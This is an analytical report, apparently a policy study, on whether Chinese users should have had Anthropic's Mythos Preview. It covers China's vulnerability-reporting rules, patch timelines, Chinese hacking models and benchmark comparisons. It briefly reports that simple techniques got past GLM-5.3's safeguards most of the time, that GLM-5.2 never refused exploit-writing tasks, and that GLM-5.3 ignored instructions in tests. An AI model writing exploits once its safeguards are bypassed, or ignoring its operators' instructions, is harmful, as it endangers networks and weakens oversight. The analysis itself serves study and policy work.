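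The model helped defenders who had it. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla credited the model with helping to find over 270 flaws. Chinese software makers had no such help, though criminals were already attacking Chinese companies. CYFIRMA's *China Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Report* lists a water supplier whose data a ransomware group reportedly exposed in February 2026, and a large manufacturer that another group claimed to have hit in December 2025.

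Americans also have a selfish reason to want Chinese networks repaired, because attacks on Chinese companies can hurt people elsewhere. In November 2023, ransomware hit the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. Chinese engineers could also have helped repair open-source software, whose maintainers were short of help. Huawei's staff have been among the biggest contributors to the Linux kernel.

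The analyst did not ask for access, however, but noted that Project Glasswing included no Chinese security company and concluded that China had to train its own model. On 17 April, China Electronics News (2026), a trade paper, also wanted China to catch up and did not suggest that Anthropic should help. It expected Mythos to hurt smaller Chinese security firms at first but to speed up the industry's move to AI, and it expected leading firms with their own models to benefit.

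### What else a Chinese user could have done with it

Chinese banks and American hospitals both use Linux, so a flaw in its kernel can expose both. A Chinese bank that asked Mythos Preview to search the kernel for flaws would have received possible ways into servers all over the world, perhaps with working exploits. Anthropic could have watched the bank's requests but not what the bank did with the answers. The bank might have told the kernel's maintainers about a flaw, kept quiet or passed it to an intelligence officer, and Anthropic might not have known which until somebody used the flaw in an attack.

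Limiting the bank to its own code would have helped only a little, because that code very probably includes open-source components that American banks also use.

The Chinese state would have had plenty of people to use such flaws. In testimony to a congressional commission, Lin (2026) cited a 2024 statement by the FBI's then director that China's hacking programme was bigger than those of all other major nations combined. The director also said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if all of those staff worked only on China. FBI directors make such statements partly to get bigger budgets, but few outside experts doubt that the programme is very large. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* argued in May that America could no longer assume it was unrivalled in cyberspace.

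### China's reporting rules

Chinese law makes it more likely that the state learns of a flaw found by a private company. Three government bodies issued rules on vulnerabilities in July 2021 that took effect that September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). Under Article 7, a company that supplies a network product (hardware or software) must report a vulnerability in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must include the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical features, and the harm it could do. The article does not list a working exploit as a required item.

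*Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), explains that the rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Researchers may not publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw either.

Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* adds that the rules forbid disclosing flaws to foreign entities, though Article 9 makes an exception for the product's own supplier. A Chinese bank could tell Microsoft, but not Google or Cisco, about an undisclosed flaw in Windows. It would therefore have struggled to be a full partner in Project Glasswing, whose members were supposed to share what they learned.

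Lawyers and analysts disagree about who has to report:

- The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* and the law firm Garrigues describe the two-day deadline as a duty of suppliers.
- Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies it to network operators, which would probably include banks and hospitals.
- Recorded Future applies it to all discovered vulnerabilities.

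The ministry seems to favour a broad reading. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many applications use to record events. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j but did not promptly tell the ministry. In response, the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the cloud business for six months, even though Alibaba had not made Log4j. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that people who find flaws in other companies' code must also report them.

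Even on the narrow reading, most flaws would reach the ministry. A bank that found a flaw in a Huawei server might not have to report it to the ministry. But to get a patch, the bank would have to tell Huawei, which would then have to tell the ministry within two days.

According to Cary and Del Rosso, the duty covers any company that does business in China. Apple and Microsoft do, so the rules may already apply to flaws they found in their own products with Mythos Preview. How far American companies comply is largely unknown.

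### Do reported flaws reach the intelligence services?

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The industry ministry has to share them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. CNCERT runs a vulnerability database and shares its contents with partner organisations so that they can protect their customers. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have linked to the theft of data from the American health insurer Anthem.

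The Ministry of State Security also collects software flaws directly. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that supply its own database, with at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers between them. The companies provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. According to the study, the ministry almost certainly checks the vulnerabilities for offensive use.

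Those numbers come to fewer than two flaws per researcher per year, while Anthropic and its partners, using Mythos Preview, reported more than ten thousand serious ones in under two months. The comparison is rough, since the Chinese figures are minimums and the two groups may rate flaws differently. But intelligence services need a constant supply of new flaws because patches make the old ones useless, and a model like this could have greatly increased that supply.

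The evidence that Chinese spies use flaws from these channels is good but mostly indirect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states flatly that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Recorded Future found in 2017 that the ministry was holding back critical flaws from its database, apparently so that hackers could use them first. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and thought the new rules were probably one reason, though it had less than a year of data.

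The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, provides more direct evidence. A researcher from the security company 360 won a prize there in 2018 for breaking into an iPhone. In the two months before Apple issued a patch, hackers used the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, included a chat about asking the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the files, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

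This supports Anthropic's worry about even sincere customers under Beijing's jurisdiction, though it doesn't mean that every Chinese hospital works for the intelligence services.

The system probably hurts Chinese defenders as well. After the 2021 rules took effect, CNCERT published fewer flaws in its database, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT was probably waiting for patches. If so, Chinese power companies learned of some flaws later because of a decision in Beijing.

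### America's own secret flaws

The US government also keeps some flaws secret so that its spies can use them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence agencies and civilian departments decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw the government has found or bought. They are supposed to disclose it unless there is a strong reason to keep it secret. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers, but it did not publish how many it kept secret.

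The National Security Agency built an exploit called EternalBlue for a secret flaw in Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years. Someone stole the exploit and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May, the WannaCry ransomware spread using EternalBlue and locked computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted British hospitals, and in China it hit universities and knocked out card payments at petrol stations.

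WannaCry supports the Chinese argument that American secrecy can endanger Chinese users. Beijing also accuses the National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), a report in a state newspaper. The same agency was using Mythos Preview in April. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the Americans would report every flaw they found with it.

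The two systems still differ in how many flaws they collect. Cary and Del Rosso point out that American researchers report flaws to companies voluntarily, and no general law requires an American bank to report an unpatched flaw to the government within two days. A flaw that JPMorganChase found with Mythos Preview would therefore have been less likely to reach a spy agency than one found by a bank in Shanghai. This is a reason to distinguish between the two banks, but it offers people in Shanghai little reassurance if the National Security Agency can run the model itself.

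### How a fix reaches China

China got some protection from Project Glasswing without taking part, because most patches are public. Suppose that one of the partners found a serious flaw in the Linux kernel. The day numbers below are only illustrative:

| Day | What happens | Who can protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds the flaw | The partner that ran the search |
| 10 | Reviewers confirm it and tell the maintainers | The partner and the maintainers |
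| 70 | The maintainers publish a patch | Anyone who installs it, in any country |
| 71 | Attackers study the patch and write an exploit | Anyone who has installed the patch |
| 90 | A Chinese bank installs the patch in its monthly update | The bank |

The bank is exposed for all 90 days, but the flaw becomes easier to find on day 70, when the patch is published. Before then, an attacker would have to find it independently or learn of it from someone who knew. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. The analyst warned that Mythos could turn a published patch into a working exploit in less than a day, while many Chinese organisations still patched once a month.

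A hospital in Ohio outside Project Glasswing would have been in the same position as the Chinese bank. The partner had an advantage for the first 70 days, when it could switch off the vulnerable feature or watch for attacks on it. China missed that early warning, as did almost everyone else. Geopolitechs notes that Singapore's cybersecurity agency simply told operators of essential services to have their boards reassess the risk.

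The early warning was also of limited use, because fixing flaws was often a bigger problem than finding them. Most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in late May, so a Chinese user with Mythos Preview would have had no patches to install for them. Many organisations also fail to install patches that have been available for years. The five flaws with the highest detection rates on CYFIRMA's list all date from between 2014 and 2019. Organisations that leave such old flaws unpatched would gain more from better IT departments than from Mythos.

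### Software made only for China

This argument does not work for software that only Chinese organisations use, such as domestic databases and government office programs. Under Project Glasswing's terms, partners could not search a Chinese company's private code. The patches that reached China would have fixed only the open-source parts of this software, and only if the company that made it added them.

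American intelligence could still search closed-source Chinese software for flaws. According to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's technical post, the model can find flaws in such software by reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its original code. Chinese software makers would have had to look for the same flaws with weaker tools.

Chinese researchers were already paying more attention to domestic software. Lawfare reports that the 2023 Tianfu Cup shifted its targets from Western products to Chinese ones. That should make Chinese networks more resilient, but it also helps the Ministry of State Security, which spies on people inside China. A flaw in a Chinese messaging app could be very useful for spying on a dissident, even if it is not much use against an American power station.

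Access would have done the most good for software made only for China, because Chinese users eventually get the patches for shared software anyway. With shared software, they would mostly have gained early knowledge of unpatched flaws, which attackers also want. Access would probably have made China somewhat safer and its hackers considerably more dangerous. Anthropic could have tried to allow searches of purely Chinese products alone, but it would have had to inspect the code to identify it, and the companies might well have refused to send it.

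### Middle courses

One option was to share fixes or early warnings but not the model. The American proposals for incident reporting that Geopolitechs describes do not seem to have covered unpatched flaws. An early warning has to describe a flaw well enough for defenders to block attacks, and a skilled attacker can often use that description to work out how to exploit the flaw.

Microsoft gives trusted security companies, including some in China, details of flaws shortly before it issues patches. In July 2025 Chinese hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software so close to a patch that Microsoft investigated whether one of these companies had leaked the details. Microsoft then stopped giving exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, and now gives them a general written description when the patch comes out. Anthropic could have offered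 China similar descriptions, but they would have added little to the public patches.

A neutral body, such as a laboratory in Singapore, could also have run Mythos Preview on code from Chinese companies and returned only the corrections. No government or company is known to have proposed this. Chinese companies would have had to send private code to a system controlled by an American company, and the corrections would still have revealed the flaws. The US government would also have had to agree, and in April it was objecting even to new users Anthropic had chosen.

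Joint testing had more support from the American experts at unofficial meetings and from Singer. Singer thought it had become more realistic because China was investing more in safety. For example, Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

Geopolitechs describes several obstacles on the Chinese side. Some experts fear that joint tests would let American spies gather information about Chinese AI companies and their government customers. They would probably reject any inspection of a model's parameters and training data, but without inspections, neither country could easily check the other's promises. Many also doubt that an agreement would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress. Others worry that a deal between the two powers would undercut China's support for AI governance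 through the United Nations.

Joint testing would not have repaired any Chinese software. Beijing might have learned how dangerous Mythos Preview was, but a Chinese bank would still have had to find the flaws in its own software. The proposals that Washington might have accepted would have done little for Chinese defenders, and the ones that would have helped them most came close to giving China the model.

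### China's own tools

Chinese companies were building substitutes well before the summer. 360, one of the country's largest security companies, said in the weeks around Mythos Preview's announcement that its AI system had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them serious. The system had also helped 360 win that year's Tianfu Cup. The company said AI had gone from an "auxiliary tool" to the "core engine" of its search for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026).

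Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined 360's claims, SecurityWeek reported. The company said its system took only minutes to find a critical Microsoft Office flaw that everyone else had missed for about eight years. It also claimed to have found a flaw in the Windows kernel, but Microsoft credits that discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Benincasa thought 360's abilities were significant but did not yet match what Anthropic had described. He compared the system to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work but does not do all of it unaided.

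The company 360 presented two new tools at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. Tulongfeng searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen automates defence and attack response, according to Quartz (2026). The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). He also warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could see the flaws in Chinese networks but China could not see those in American networks, according to OODAloop's *China's Mythos Moment*. His warning is an argument for finding flaws in American systems as well as for repairing Chinese ones.

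Zhou admitted that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind the best Western ones, but did not clearly explain what the percentage measures. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* explains that 360 tries to make up the difference by combining several AI agents with its own security expertise and automated tools. This is sensible, because a weaker model can find more flaws if experts tell it where to look and other programs check its answers. But it would make Tulongfeng a different kind of product from Mythos Preview, which found and exploited flaws with little human help.

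Zhou said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities. Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*. The rest may be false alarms, or the authorities may not have checked them yet. By comparison, Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed about 91 per cent of the flaws they assessed.

No independent test of Tulongfeng appears to be public, including on CyberGym or the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, so the claim that it is similar to Mythos rests on 360's word. The timing of the comparison favored 360, because Anthropic's newest models were offline under the US government's order. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) presented Tulongfeng as one of two products meant to fill the gap.

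Other Chinese companies and universities were working on the same problem. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and elite state universities building AI agents and training specialists for defence and attack. In May the security company NSFOCUS published *Security Plan for "AI Threats"* (2026), a report on Mythos and tests of AI models in attack and defence, with advice for businesses.

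How much safer these tools make Chinese users will depend partly on whether the flaws they find are reported. The chief executive of 360 said in 2017 that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China", according to Cary and Del Rosso. If 360 still follows that view, any flaw in Windows or Linux that it doesn't report would remain unpatched on Chinese computers too.

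## How long could a refusal keep such abilities from China?

Anthropic's refusal could keep abilities like Mythos Preview's from China only until a Chinese lab built a similar model. In spring 2026, most estimates put that between six months and a year away. In less than five months, a Chinese lab had built a model with a similar ability to write exploits.

### The estimates made that spring

CAISI explained its method in the most detail. On 1 May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. It ran the model on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

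CAISI then used item response theory, a method from exam design, treating the models as students and the tasks as questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI found the values that best fitted all the results, plotted each country's best models by release date, and measured how much later China reached a given level. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was about equal to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

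All five fields counted equally, so cybersecurity made up only a fifth of the estimate. CAISI was measuring general ability, not forecasting when China would have a model that could hack as well as Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Because the gap varied so much, the average is a poor guide to any single ability.

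Dario Amodei put the gap at six to twelve months, and some officials put it at nine to twelve after Mythos Preview appeared. Both estimates seem to have been judgements rather than calculations, so outsiders can't check them.

Counting from the announcement on 7 April gives these dates:

| Source | Estimated lag | When China would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | November 2026 (August 2026 to June 2027) |
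| CAISI | 8 months | December 2026 |
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Some officials | 9 to 12 months | January to April 2027 |

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, seemed to contradict all of them. Its 2026 edition put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one.

### How a gap can be both 2.7 per cent and eight months

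The Stanford comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, which means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Voters mostly judge everyday conversations, which are often too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

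The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any of the models.

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 145. According to Epoch AI, the best models were gaining 14 points a year, so the gap of about seven points was equal to about six months of progress.

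Easy tests also hide differences between models. CAISI scored GPT-5.5's ability 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro's, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, and the two would look almost equal. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a harder task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 61 per cent of the time.

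GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored about 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, but on a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32 per cent. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made its model look about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance so that it could not pick them based on the results.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, is an even clearer case. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week after the announcement, government testers found that K3 could not complete a single exploit on a test where the leading models averaged 20.

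### Chinese models in June and July

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (Zhipu) released on 16 June, was the first sign that China's lag in hacking might be shorter than eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its general ability as similar to that of a model from December 2025, six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, whereas open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was closer to seven months for attacks on whole simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November.

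Yet GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model earns partial credit for each step towards a full exploit, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent.

A lag of four months understated the gap because it put open-weight models level with the closed models of February, just before the jump. Epoch AI found something similar in general ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points, a gain that would take about seven months at the usual pace. The UK institute warned that its figures were not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

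Kimi K3 did not repeat them. The two government institutes tested it together in July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench but never ran arbitrary code. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 when the AI Security Institute first tested it in April.

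Kimi K3 still showed progress. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 no publicly tested model could solve any of the company's long attack scenarios. The best closed models began solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved some a few months later.

### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company had trained the model specifically for this work, and it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

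Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). It also said that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, in work with Chinese universities and security firms.

Anthropic's tests largely confirmed the exploit scores reported by GLM-5.3's developer. A company's own scores deserve some suspicion, as DeepSeek's had shown in April, but Anthropic had little reason to flatter a competitor. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」*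 (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞.

The ExploitBench scores show how quickly this happened:

| Model | Announced (2026) | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |

The testers used somewhat different setups (the joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent), so small differences mean little.

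By this measure, China came close to Mythos Preview in just over four months, half the time CAISI's figure implied. Only the low end of Epoch AI's range was that short. The true lag between the labs is somewhat longer, because Anthropic built its model before announcing it. Z.ai may also have drawn on American work by distilling Claude, as Anthropic alleges.

GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview at everything. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on several other security and coding tests. In October Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model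 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A model that writes good exploits but often fails to complete a long attack is still very useful to a skilled hacker, who can do the remaining steps.

When GLM-5.3 appeared in August, China had nearly caught up with the model it had asked for in April, but the best American models had improved since then. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that they averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench in July, well ahead of GLM-5.3.

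Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows little about how far China could have got by autumn. Announced in late October, it scored 65.7 per cent on a difficult test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. But Moonshot had removed security-related data from the model's training because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). A low hacking score would partly reflect that choice. Neither government institute appears to have published a security test of DeepSeek's V4.1, so GLM-5.3 remains the best evidence of what Chinese models can do.

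### What the open weights changed

Until August, China's access to these abilities depended on a few American companies. Even in April, Anthropic was not the only one that mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on the UK institute's expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 in China without safeguards, Anthropic's refusal would have achieved very little.

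Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A bank in Shanghai could then search its private code for vulnerabilities without needing a company's permission or sending the code to an American server. A ransomware gang could do the same if it got hold of a copy of the bank's code.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but not for a rented server. The UK institute estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both earlier Chinese models, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

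A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The UK institute points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Z.ai's two weeks of extra testing could not preserve these options after release.

The safeguards were also weak to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks.

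OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with such strong hacking skills. Nathan Lambert, who had doubted the White House's charge against Moonshot, was less worried. Blanco reported that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that he thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models.

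Lambert's point is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims often take months to discover an intrusion and can rarely tell which model the attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computers.

The refusal therefore delayed China's access to such abilities by somewhat less than five months. A head start of this length helps an organisation that patches within days much more than one that takes a year.

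### Does denial slow China down or speed it up?

Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the United States should widen its lead. He mainly proposes keeping advanced chips and the tools for making them away from China. Labs need computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and America's advantage in chips is far bigger than its advantage in models. McGuire's estimates of Huawei's output match those in Anthropic's 2028 paper. In his view, as in that paper, Washington could lengthen the gap by cutting Chinese labs off from American chips and from American models' answers.

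The best support for McGuire comes from Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well American policy was working.

GLM-5.3 is evidence against this argument, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost nine times as many as GLM-5.3, but is much worse at writing exploits. Z.ai got better results from a smaller model by training it for the task. Computing power may well decide who has the best general model, but a lab apparently needs much less of it to develop one dangerous skill. A chip embargo would have to be extremely tight to prevent that.

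Critics of the chip controls argue that they make China try harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said they had spurred Chinese competitors, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang was not a neutral judge, because he wanted to sell more chips in China, but Nvidia's lost sales did leave Huawei with customers it might not otherwise have won.

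Washington put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, and 19 months later the company released the strongest open-weight hacking model in the world. The UK institute's figures also show open-weight models catching up while the controls were in force. The critics say denial sped Chinese labs up, but this is better evidence that it failed to stop them. The same labs were allegedly distilling American models and getting round the chip rules, and nobody knows how quickly they would have progressed with unlimited Nvidia chips. They would probably have moved faster, at least for the first few years.

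Refusing a model also differs from refusing chips in how much it motivates a country to make its own. A country that cannot buy chips has a reason to build factories, which might make it independent over ten years. The refusal of Mythos Preview can have added little to Chinese labs' motivation, because they had a reason to act as soon as Anthropic announced the model. On 17 April, almost four weeks before the public knew about the exchange in Singapore, China Electronics News was already calling for China to catch up.

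Granting access might well have sped up Chinese labs more than refusing it. They would still have wanted a model that the US government could not switch off, and they could have used Mythos Preview's answers to train one.

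## What part did Mythos and the refusal play in the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026?

President Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May 2026, the day after the New York Times reported that Anthropic had turned down the Chinese request. During the visit, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI after a two-year gap. Claude Mythos Preview very probably helped bring about that agreement. The refusal probably made little difference, because officials had been preparing to discuss AI for weeks before it became public.

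### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments had held official talks on AI only once. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to them at their 2023 summit in San Francisco, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, exactly two years before Trump met Xi. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes the meeting as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

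MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, not the extreme risks that Singer describes. Either way, the Americans did not get a detailed technical discussion, and the Chinese got no relief from export controls.

Chinese scholars view the Geneva meeting more favorably. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes it as a pivotal step and traces the breakdown to 2025, when the second Trump administration did not schedule another round. These explanations are compatible, since a poor first meeting gave Washington little reason to hold a second, and the new administration did not seek one.

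In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi made the two countries' only joint statement on AI that year, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

### How AI got onto the agenda

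The first public sign of new talks came on 24 April 2026, when a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the summit agenda. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the White House had accused China-based entities of distillation on 23 April. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was organising the summit on the American side, also confirmed the agenda item.

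Renshaw (2026), *Trump calls Xi meeting important trip, says US leads in AI*, reported that Trump said on 4 May he would remind Xi that the United States was leading in AI. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions about AI. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* describes the plan as regular meetings on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks with open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists.

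Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* reported that Bessent was leading the American side and that Beijing had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister, but had not yet designated Bessent's counterpart. A later Reuters story, carried on 13 May in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, cited a source briefed on China's outreach who said Beijing itself had suggested a channel led by Bessent and Liao. The story added that expectations were low, partly because neither man's ministry specialises in AI.

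There were practical reasons to use finance officials anyway. Fudan University notes that David Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, and that American and Chinese trade and economic negotiators were already discussing AI. Bessent's Treasury was also responding to Mythos at home by working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched their software.

On 7 May a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry who would lead the talks for China. Spokesman Lin Jian replied that the two countries were in communication about Trump's visit and that he had no information on that question, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026*. Chinese spokespeople often answer this way before a summit, so the reply reveals little, although Lin could easily have dismissed the story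 and didn't.

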